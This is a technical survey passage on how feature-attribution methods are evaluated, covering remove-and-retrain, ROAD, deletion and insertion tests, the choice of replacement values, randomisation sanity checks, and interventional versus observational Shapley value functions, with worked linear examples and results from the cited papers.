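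So the original model needs $x_3$, even though the label can be predicted from the data without it. The artificial data also had noise shared by all 16 features, and a least-squares model generally gives weight to the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel that noise. A ranking that puts those twelve features first is wrong about which features carry information about the label, but partly right about the model.

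### Two correlated features

The 2020 article describes a simpler case, in which a dataset has two highly correlated features and the model uses only the first, $x_1$. Suppose both features are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.99, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. The table shows the model's accuracy after replacing one feature with its mean.

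| Feature replaced | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, which the model uses | 50% | 95.5% |
| $x_2$, which the model ignores | 100% | 100% |

Removing $x_1$ reduces the original model's accuracy to chance, while removing $x_2$ has no effect, so the plain ablation test correctly identifies $x_1$ as the feature the model uses. A model retrained without $x_1$ uses $x_2$ instead and is almost as accurate. If the two features were perfectly correlated, it would be just as accurate, and ROAR would give the correct attribution the same score as one that credits only $x_2$.

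Hooker and colleagues expected redundancy to cause problems and recommended testing several removal fractions, so that a sudden drop in accuracy would reveal a redundant group. But the drop doesn't show which feature in the group the model uses, because accuracy falls to 50% once both are removed, in either order. For models that select features, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. This would fix the example, but it requires knowing what the model ignores, which is part of what the attribution is meant to find out. They consider masking unnecessary for deep networks because every input can contribute, but an input that can contribute may not do so.

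Photographs are highly redundant. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks kept their full accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until 70% of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients. ROAR can't show whether the attribution maps were poor or the remaining pixels carried the same information as the removed ones.

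Retraining measures how well a new model can predict the label from the features that remain. The original network affects the result only through the ranking. The result is useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements are irreplaceable, but much less useful to an engineer checking what a particular model relies on. This difference is one form of the dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

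### Information in the shape of the hole

Removing pixels leaves a visible pattern that shows where they were. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution map marks the object, so the test paints the object grey. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey patch to tell left from right, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

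They call this class information leakage, and it can be large. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which mark the pixels the map selects but omit their colours. For one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

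$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add to what the altered image already provides. When a single colour fills the hole, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second.

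Their solution, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the hole harder to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If a missing pixel's direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and its diagonal ones 0.3, its new value is 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect exact averages.

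Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing highest scores first or lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing highest scores first or lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
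| With or without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the neighbour fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so ROAD skips it. This cut the time to test one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The fill itself did change the ranking. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients moved from last to first among four variants. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because the fill depends on how pixels relate to their neighbours.

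### Both tests favour blurry maps

Agreement between tests is encouraging, but it can come from a shared bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found one such bias by comparing two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which used the network. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they removed half of each image and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. A map can therefore score well under ROAR simply by marking solid blocks.

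They then smoothed existing attribution maps and ran the tests again. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet Gaussian smoothing improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had earlier reported that smoothing one method's maps made its ROAR result as good as the best.

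ROAD probably keeps the bias because its fill works best on isolated pixels. The fill gives a removed pixel with intact neighbours nearly its old value, so removing that pixel changes little, even if the network relied on it heavily.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better than one that has some. Suppose the inputs are two coin flips, the label is the first flip, and half of all models rely on the first flip and half on the second. An informative map marks the flip that the model relies on. Removing that flip and retraining gives an average accuracy of 75%. A map that marks the first flip for every model lowers accuracy to 50%, so it scores better.

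The shape of their maps may therefore explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad in the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their removals over the image. Song and colleagues don't reject ROAR, but they advise against ranking methods by its scores alone and recommend reporting how blurry the maps are.

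### Comparing with an untrained network

The model-randomisation check keeps the image fixed and compares a trained network with a random one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced the check, also randomised Inception v3 in stages, from the top layer down. Gradient maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same.

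For integrated gradients, the answer depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline persists because each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which with a black baseline equals the pixel's brightness, whatever the network has learned. The random weights scramble the signs of the scores, but plotting absolute values hides that change.

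Matching maps can also be correct. On the altered MNIST with scattered noise, expected gradients would fail the check even though its map for the accurate network is right, because the random network has not learned to favor any pixels and also responds to pixels all over the image.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ordinary images can have the same problem. In standard MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a method might reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must use different pixels from a random one. In one, each image pairs two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this check, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for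 the random one. The plain gradient also passed, so the check gives no reason to prefer either method.

Passing the randomisation check proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does extremely well on it, because two independent noise maps have nothing in common. They also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so its score should stay near zero. In their tests, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat integrated gradients on an occlusion test.

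The check can still detect a method that ignores the network, provided the task requires different maps. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, though the altered MNIST suggests that whether it is necessary depends on the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to interpretability methods in general, using results from randomised networks as the null hypothesis in a statistical test.

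Sturmfels and colleagues had a broader concern that nobody knows what an accurate network's attribution map should look like on natural images. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) provide supporting evidence in *What Pixels Are Enough?* They searched for small sets of pixels that preserve a network's output and found that different architectures often need different regions of the same image.

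### How much text is left

Ablation tests on language models remove words instead of pixels, and some of them don't remove the same amount for every method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine one such test, Soft-NS. It scales each word's attribution to a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the word with that probability. Otherwise it blanks the word, by setting the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. The result is

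$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the model's predicted probabilities move when some words are blank, and $\Delta_0$ is how far they move when all are. Higher is better.

A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text and does well without identifying which words matter. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new scores average a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41, and taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The ranking of the words doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

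The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking words inside the model, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. The last two columns are on different scales, so only the order within each is comparable.

| Method | Average words kept | Original Soft-NS | Soft-NS with matched retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
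| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second in the original test and last once every method kept the same expected share of the words. Attention weights and value zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two. Much of the original ranking reflected how many words each method kept.

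Not every method scores well when the amount is matched. In the companion test, which removes high-scored words instead of keeping them, random scores still narrowly beat integrated gradients on the same reviews (0.412 against 0.410). Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about a half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context than a few words provide or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Grad-ELLM's own results should also be read with some caution, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using the same scores they report.

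The correction also does not resolve the out-of-distribution objection. Huang and Chan acknowledge that even when every method blanks the same number of words, the resulting text may still differ from anything that occurs naturally.

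## How the replacement value decides which attribution method wins

Every ablation test has to replace the features it removes with something. In the 2020 comparison, a blurred baseline matched the leaders when the test also used blurred pixels as the replacement value, which suggests that the choice of replacement can bias the result. A three-feature model is enough to show how.

### Each ranking wins its own test

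Let $f(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ and take the input $(0.5, 3, 0.9)$, where the output is $2 + 3 + 1.8 = 6.8$. Suppose the features' averages in the data are $(0, 2.5, 0.1)$.

If the test replaces features with zero, removing features 1, 2 and 3 lowers the output by 2, 3 and 1.8 respectively, so the output falls fastest when they are removed in the order 2, 1, 3. If it replaces them with their means, the drops are 2, 0.5 and 1.6, and the output falls fastest in the order 1, 3, 2. Feature 2 moves from first to last because its value of 3 is far from zero but close to its mean.

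| Replacement value | Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2, 1, 3 | 6.8, 3.8, 1.8, 0 |
| Zero | 1, 3, 2 | 6.8, 4.8, 3.0, 0 |
| Mean | 2, 1, 3 | 6.8, 6.3, 4.3, 2.7 |
| Mean | 1, 3, 2 | 6.8, 4.8, 3.2, 2.7 |

Each order wins under one replacement value and loses under the other, although the model and the input stay the same.

Integrated gradients gives the same rankings from the two matching baselines, with scores of $(2, 3, 1.8)$ from zeros and $(2, 0.5, 1.6)$ from means. In general, replacing feature $i$ of a linear model with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, whichever other features are already missing. This drop is also the feature's integrated gradients score with baseline $r$, and the area under the curve is smallest when the largest drops come first. A baseline identical to the replacement value therefore always gets the best possible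 result on a linear model, so that result is not evidence that the baseline represents missingness well.

Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether uniform noise would be a better baseline in a test that also replaced pixels with uniform noise. For a linear model it is, at least on average over the noise.

### Two propositions about linear models

In *Back to the Baseline*, Agustin Picard, Thibaut Boissin and colleagues prove a related result for six attribution methods on a linear model. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights $w_i$. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients from zero all rank the features by $w_i x_i$. RISE also gives this ranking. It scores a feature by averaging the model's output over randomly masked copies of the input in which that feature is still visible.

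Picard and colleagues' first proposition is that when a test replaces features with zero, the four methods that rank by $w_i x_i$ have the lowest possible deletion score, which agrees with the example above. Integrated gradients is one of the four only because they use a zero baseline, and it would have lost with the mean baseline.

Their second proposition concerns a test that adds random noise, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, to each removed feature. It states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are now the best methods, because the test should remove the largest weights first. The sign is wrong. The noise averages $+0.5$, so removing feature $i$ changes the expected output by $+w_i/2$. In the three-feature model every weight is positive, so every removal *raises* the output, and the lowest curve comes from starting with the smallest weight:

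| Order of removal | Expected output after 1, 2 and 3 removals |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (largest weight first) | 8.8, 9.8, 10.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 (smallest weight first) | 7.3, 8.3, 10.3 |

The gradient gives the worst possible ranking here. The proof in the appendix derives a suitable weighted sum of the $w_i$ but then applies the rearrangement inequality in the wrong direction. This inequality gives the pairing of two lists that minimises the sum of their products. The proof for zero replacement makes the same error, but its coefficients are also in the wrong order, so the two errors cancel. With noise centred on zero, the expected output wouldn't change and every ranking would tie.

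After the correction, the best feature ranking for replacing with zero still differs from the best one for adding this noise, so no attribution method is best under every replacement value, even for a linear model.

### Eleven replacement values on a ResNet50

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images. They tried 11 replacement values:

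- five flat colours, namely zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median and the mean of the image itself
- uniform noise and Gaussian noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled either across the whole picture or within a small area
- two versions that scramble the image's frequencies, one their strengths and the other their phases

The deletion ranking of attribution methods changed substantially with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could pick the value to favour a particular method. Deletion rankings on a vision transformer were equally unreliable.

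Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. This is odd because on a linear model the same ranking is best for both scores, so insertion should depend just as much on the replacement value. They attribute the difference to the insertion test's starting image, which is made entirely of the replacement and is unlike anything in the training data. A method does well if it quickly brings the image back to something the network can handle, which favours similar methods whatever the replacement is.

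They checked this by measuring how far the altered image was, at each step, from the nearest training image in the network's own feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. They used 80% as a cut-off to mark the steps where most of the score builds up, so it is only a rough guide to the share. The pattern makes sense because a good ranking pushes the insertion curve up early, so much of the area under it comes from images that are still mostly replacement values.

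Stable insertion rankings are weak evidence that the rankings are right. Eleven tests can agree because they all depend on how the network reacts to strange images.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Deletion removes the most important features first. Another test removes the least important first, and a good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show that these tests can disagree badly. They compare integrated gradients, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

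| Replacement value | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from a random training image | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| | Least important | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Patches painted in by a diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

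Integrated gradients comes first twice and last twice.

Part of the problem is that some replacement values do more damage overall than others. Blücher and colleagues measured this by removing random regions and averaging the probability of the original class as more of the image disappeared. The replacement value had the largest effect on this average, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

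If removing regions at random already destroys the prediction, the curves for removing important regions first all drop towards zero and hardly separate good methods from bad ones. The curves for removing unimportant regions first have more room to differ. The reverse holds when the replacement value is mild enough that random removal changes the prediction little, because the curves for removing important regions first then have more room to differ.

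The remedy Blücher and colleagues propose, the symmetric relevance gain, is essentially DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score with the same replacement value in both. The subtraction cancels out the curve for random removal. They report that it gave consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies. Many of those strategies share a replacement value, because the study used five values and also varied other settings, such as the regions.

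Cancelling the overall damage doesn't remove the problem in the three-feature model. There the difficulty is that zero and the mean change *different* features the most. Adding up the outputs for each direction of removal and subtracting gives these combined scores:

| Replacement value | Ranking 2, 1, 3 | Ranking 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.4 | −2.0 |
| Mean | −2.2 | 3.0 |

Each ranking still wins its own test, and by a wide margin.

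Picard and colleagues found that the problem persists in practice. When they computed the combined score for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values on a ResNet50, the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement value. They suggest that the earlier result looked stable because it left out replacement values that remove a lot of information. They don't give a single number for the instability, so it is hard to tell whether the combined score still improves on deletion alone. It probably does when replacement values differ mainly in how harsh they are.

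### Can a replacement be both empty and familiar?

A good replacement value should remove the information in a region and leave an image that the network can still handle normally. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by how far the logits fell, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing replacement values did well on both. Those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution.

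An image that looks empty to a person may still contain evidence for the network. A ResNet50 given images made of nothing but the replacement confidently predicted a class for most of them. The effect of the replacement also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture, covering parts of the image with the mean colour. The standard network's prediction collapsed quickly, but a version trained with heavy image augmentation had learned to ignore flat patches and stayed confident even when most of the picture was gone.

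Picard and colleagues therefore build a replacement image for each network. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. They set the strengths $\rho$ to the dataset's average, so that the image has roughly natural texture, and search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|\,h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\rho\, e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

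Here $h$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the search succeeds, the last layer's output depends only on its own constant terms. The resulting images looked very different across nine networks, and on the network used for the comparison, the new image gave a better trade-off than the existing replacement values.

This is a sensible way to define "empty", but it doesn't determine which attribution method should win, because many images could meet the condition on the network's features about equally well. A ResNet50 has 2,048 values in that layer and 150,528 in its input. The best ranking would depend on which of these images was used. In the three-feature model, the equivalent condition is an output of 0. Both $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, -1)$ satisfy it, but the best order of removal is 2, 1, 3 for one and 3, 2, 1 for the other.

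The low out-of-distribution score is also partly a result of how the image is constructed. If an image's features are all zero, its distance from the training data in feature space is at most the length of the shortest training feature vector. The score is weak evidence of how the network handles a photograph with pieces of that image pasted into it, which is the input an ablation test uses.

### The husky in the snow

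Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the removed region with content that fits the surroundings. The result usually looks realistic, which seems to answer the out-of-distribution objection.

Picard and colleagues reject inpainting with a well-known example. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky only by the snow in the background. A correct attribution map marks the snow, so the deletion test removes it first. Given a dog in a winter landscape, the inpainting model paints new snow, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the correct map gets a bad score. If a wrong map marks the dog instead, the inpainting model may cover the dog with more snow, which adds evidence for the class.

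They also show that a diffusion model rebuilds pictures with the same content after two very different sets of pixels are removed, one random and one structured. Both sets would get similar deletion scores, although at most one of the corresponding pixel rankings can be right.

The unchanged output shows that the rest of the photograph was enough to reconstruct the snow, but not whether the classifier was using the snow. An attribution map should show the latter if its purpose is to check a particular model.

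### Did a matching grey decide the Gaussian result?

The comparison by Kavak and Wachinger, in which an average over 16 Gaussian baselines did best, may have the same problem. All five of their metrics that alter pixels replace them with the dataset's mean colour. For ImageNet this is 0.485 red, 0.456 green and 0.406 blue on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the Gaussian baselines' average of 0.5 in every channel. Kavak and Wachinger chose the mean colour so that the replacement would differ from the black baseline of ordinary integrated gradients. This is reasonable, but on a linear model it shifts the advantage to any baseline centred near grey.

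The match can't explain the whole result, though. Expected gradients used images from the dataset as baselines. Their average is the dataset's mean, so they match the replacement value at least as well as the 16 Gaussian baselines do. Expected gradients still had a worse deletion score, 0.174 against 0.090 for the Gaussian baselines (lower is better).

The 16 baselines used far more computation than expected gradients, but a single Gaussian baseline used roughly the same amount and scored 0.127. A single draw matches the mean colour poorly, since a typical value lies about 0.36 from mid-grey on the same scale. If only matching averages mattered, the single draw should have clearly lost.

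Four of the nine metrics don't replace any pixels. The 16 Gaussian baselines came first on three of these and second on the fourth, so their success doesn't depend entirely on the replacement value.

The gap between the Gaussian and black baselines is less certain. Integrated gradients with a black baseline had a deletion score of 0.264, and some of its deficit may come from the mismatch between that baseline and the grey replacement pixels. Rerunning the test with black or blurred replacement pixels would show how much.

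A different experiment comes closer to testing the match directly. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, explain the predictions of VMamba, an image classifier that reads the picture as sequences of patches in four directions. They score each attribution method by the difference between removing the least and the most important pixels first, with the mean colour as the replacement value. On 1,000 ImageNet images, integrated gradients scored as follows:

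| Baseline for integrated gradients | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Mean colour, identical to the replacement value | 0.32 |
| Blurred copy | 2.11 |
| Average over four uniform-noise images | 2.52 |

The baseline that matched the replacement value was by far the worst. The gap between mean colour and noise was similar on another 1,000 images (0.42 against 2.54). A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, but in a deep network the slopes along the path from a flat grey image may have little to do with what happens when a few pixels of a photograph turn grey.

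This also bears on Kavak and Wachinger's study, which lacks a comparison with a single grey baseline. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour, so the noise must have helped VMamba's maps in some way that its average colour doesn't explain. There are two reasons for caution. First, the noise baselines used about four times as many gradient evaluations. Second, Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so their test removes strong evidence *against* the class early, which the linear argument doesn't cover.

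The match between baseline and replacement value biases ablation tests, and on a linear model it alone determines which attribution method scores best. In deep networks, other properties of the baseline can easily outweigh this match.

### A second replacement value

The easiest safeguard is to keep the attribution maps and repeat the test with another replacement value. Kakati and Puhan did this for their own method, MambaLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image back through the network. The closest competing method was MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba networks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for MambaLIFT's lead.

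| Replacement value | VMamba-T (smaller) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Blurred copy | 0.00 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

With mean-colour replacement, MambaLIFT was significantly better on both networks. With blur, Kakati and Puhan conclude only that it was no worse on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger one. They had chosen both methods' settings using the mean-colour test on separate images, so the mean-colour result may partly reflect tuning to that replacement value. Their score already combines both directions of removal, so the difference between the two results is further evidence that combining them doesn't make the replacement value irrelevant.

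### Training a map to pass the test

One can optimise a deletion or insertion score directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this with a method called Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the attribution map. For each training image, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest, and adjust the second network to keep the classifier's original prediction as probable as possible.

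Ra-NEM had the highest average score over four classifiers, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients, but it came fifth on the VGG16 network. The score was calculated as insertion with blurred pixels minus deletion with zeros.

Møller and colleagues also varied the replacement value on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network:

| Replacement value | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
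|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order of the three methods stays the same throughout, which is more reassuring than Picard and colleagues' results suggest. But a ranking of three methods with large gaps between them is much less likely to change than a ranking of fifteen, and Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur.

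A high score is also weaker evidence for a method trained to maximise that score than for one that never used it. Kavak and Wachinger raise this objection to DiffIG, another method from 2026, which steers its paths with a predictor trained on the same insertion-minus-deletion gap used to evaluate it. The training seems to have mattered little for DiffIG, which kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off. Most of its gain appears to come from averaging over many paths.

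Ra-NEM depends on its training much more. Møller and colleagues randomly switched between noise, zero and blur during training so that the network would not adapt to one replacement value. This is a good precaution, but it means that Ra-NEM was trained on every replacement value in the table. A test with patches from other photographs would be harder to pass by training alone.

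## Two ways to hide a feature: breaking or keeping its correlations

An inpainting model that fills a gap with new snow bases the fill on the rest of the photograph, while pasting in a patch from another photograph doesn't take the rest into account. Shapley values involve the same choice, because calculating them requires the output of the model being explained when only some of the features are known. The value function is the rule that supplies this output.

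Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and we know only that the patient is 80. We could run the model on an age of 80 combined with the blood pressures of all patients, including the twenty-year-olds, and average the outputs. This is the interventional value function, which breaks the correlation between the two features. Or we could use only the blood pressures of patients who are about 80. This is the observational value function, which keeps the correlation.

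In symbols, let $S$ be the set of known features, $x_S$ their values in the input, and $\bar S$ the remaining features. With $X$ a random record from the data,

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Both value functions give the average output when no features are known and $f(x)$ when all of them are, so the Shapley values add up to the same total either way, but the total is divided differently among the features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

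Many papers write the interventional version as $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. The *do* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. Observing that a patient is 80 makes high blood pressure more likely, but typing 80 into the model's age field doesn't change the blood pressure field.

### Two linear examples

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$. Both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is $(1, 1)$. If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.8.

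| Known features | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. With the interventional values, $x_1$ adds 1 in either position and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. With the observational values,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4 .$$

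The 0.4 reflects how much $x_2$ reveals about the output when $x_1$ is unknown. At the input $(0, 1)$, the output equals its average of 0, and the interventional scores are both 0. The observational scores are −0.4 and 0.4, because knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output, and then learning that $x_1 = 0$ brings it back to 0.

Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The features are standard normal, and in one version only features 2 and 3 are correlated, with coefficient $r$. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3 for any $r$.

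For the observational scores, feature 1 always adds 1, so we can set it aside. Knowing $x_2$ alone gives $2 + 3r$, knowing $x_3$ alone gives $3 + 2r$, and knowing both gives 5. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(2 + 3r) + \tfrac12\big(5 - (3 + 2r)\big) = 2 + \tfrac r2, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac r2 .$$

At $r = 0.5$ the scores are 2.25 and 2.75, and as $r$ approaches 1 they both approach 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe this as correlation splitting the credit between the two features. With a negative correlation, the scores at this input move apart, to 1.75 and 3.25 at $r = -0.5$.

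### How programs estimate them

The interventional value function is easy to estimate. A program overwrites the features in $S$ with the input's values in many training records, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. Sampling is unnecessary for a linear model, because the Shapley values are exactly $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ is its mean.

The observational value function is much harder. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ possible sets of known features, each with its own conditional distribution. Researchers have tried several shortcuts:

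- average the outputs over the training records that match the input exactly on the known features
- weight the training records by how close they are to the input on those features
- assume that the data follow a simple distribution, such as the multivariate normal
- train a generative model to fill in the missing features
- train a second network to predict the model's output from partly masked inputs

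Exact matching fails on continuous data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in the input is unique in the dataset, matching on any one feature leaves only the input itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. For $f = x_1$, two features would score 0.5 each even if they were uncorrelated, when the right scores are 1 and 0. After Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to medical records from 442 people with diabetes, all ten features got identical scores, although their linear model used only three.

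Weighting the records by closeness avoids this but adds a setting to choose. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) developed a version that gives a record at distance $\text{dist}$ the weight $\exp(-\text{dist}^2/2\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma$ is very small, only the closest record counts, and the result is close to exact matching. If $\sigma$ is very large, all records count equally, and the estimate becomes the interventional one. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore determine which of the two value functions a program computes.

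The normal assumption is convenient because the conditional mean has a formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. With two standard normal features it reduces to the correlation times the known value, which is where the 0.8 came from. For a linear model this mean is all that the calculation needs. Nonlinear models need the whole conditional distribution, and real data are often far from normal.

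Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues developed the last two shortcuts, the generative model and the second network, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), Yeh, Lee and colleagues prove that if the second network fits its training data perfectly, it reproduces exact matching, with all its problems. They acknowledge that strong regularisation can prevent this, so the result is more a warning about very flexible networks than a proof that the approach fails.

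### A warning about names

Papers also call the interventional value function "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the observational one "conditional" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie. Papers apply these labels inconsistently. Chen and colleagues list work by Aas and by Frye as observational and work by Sundararajan and Najmi as interventional, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists them the other way round.

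A method's code can also differ from its definition. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) compare several methods on this point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Kernel SHAP, a popular program for approximating Shapley values, is defined with an observational value function but estimates the interventional one because it assumes that features are independent.

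"Marginal" can refer to two methods. The program can draw all the missing features from the same record, which keeps the correlations among them, or draw each from a separate record, which breaks them. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with $f = x_1x_2$ and data split equally between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The average output is 0.5 if both features come from one record and 0.25 if they come from separate records, so the choice also changes the total to be divided among the features.

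### The case for following the model

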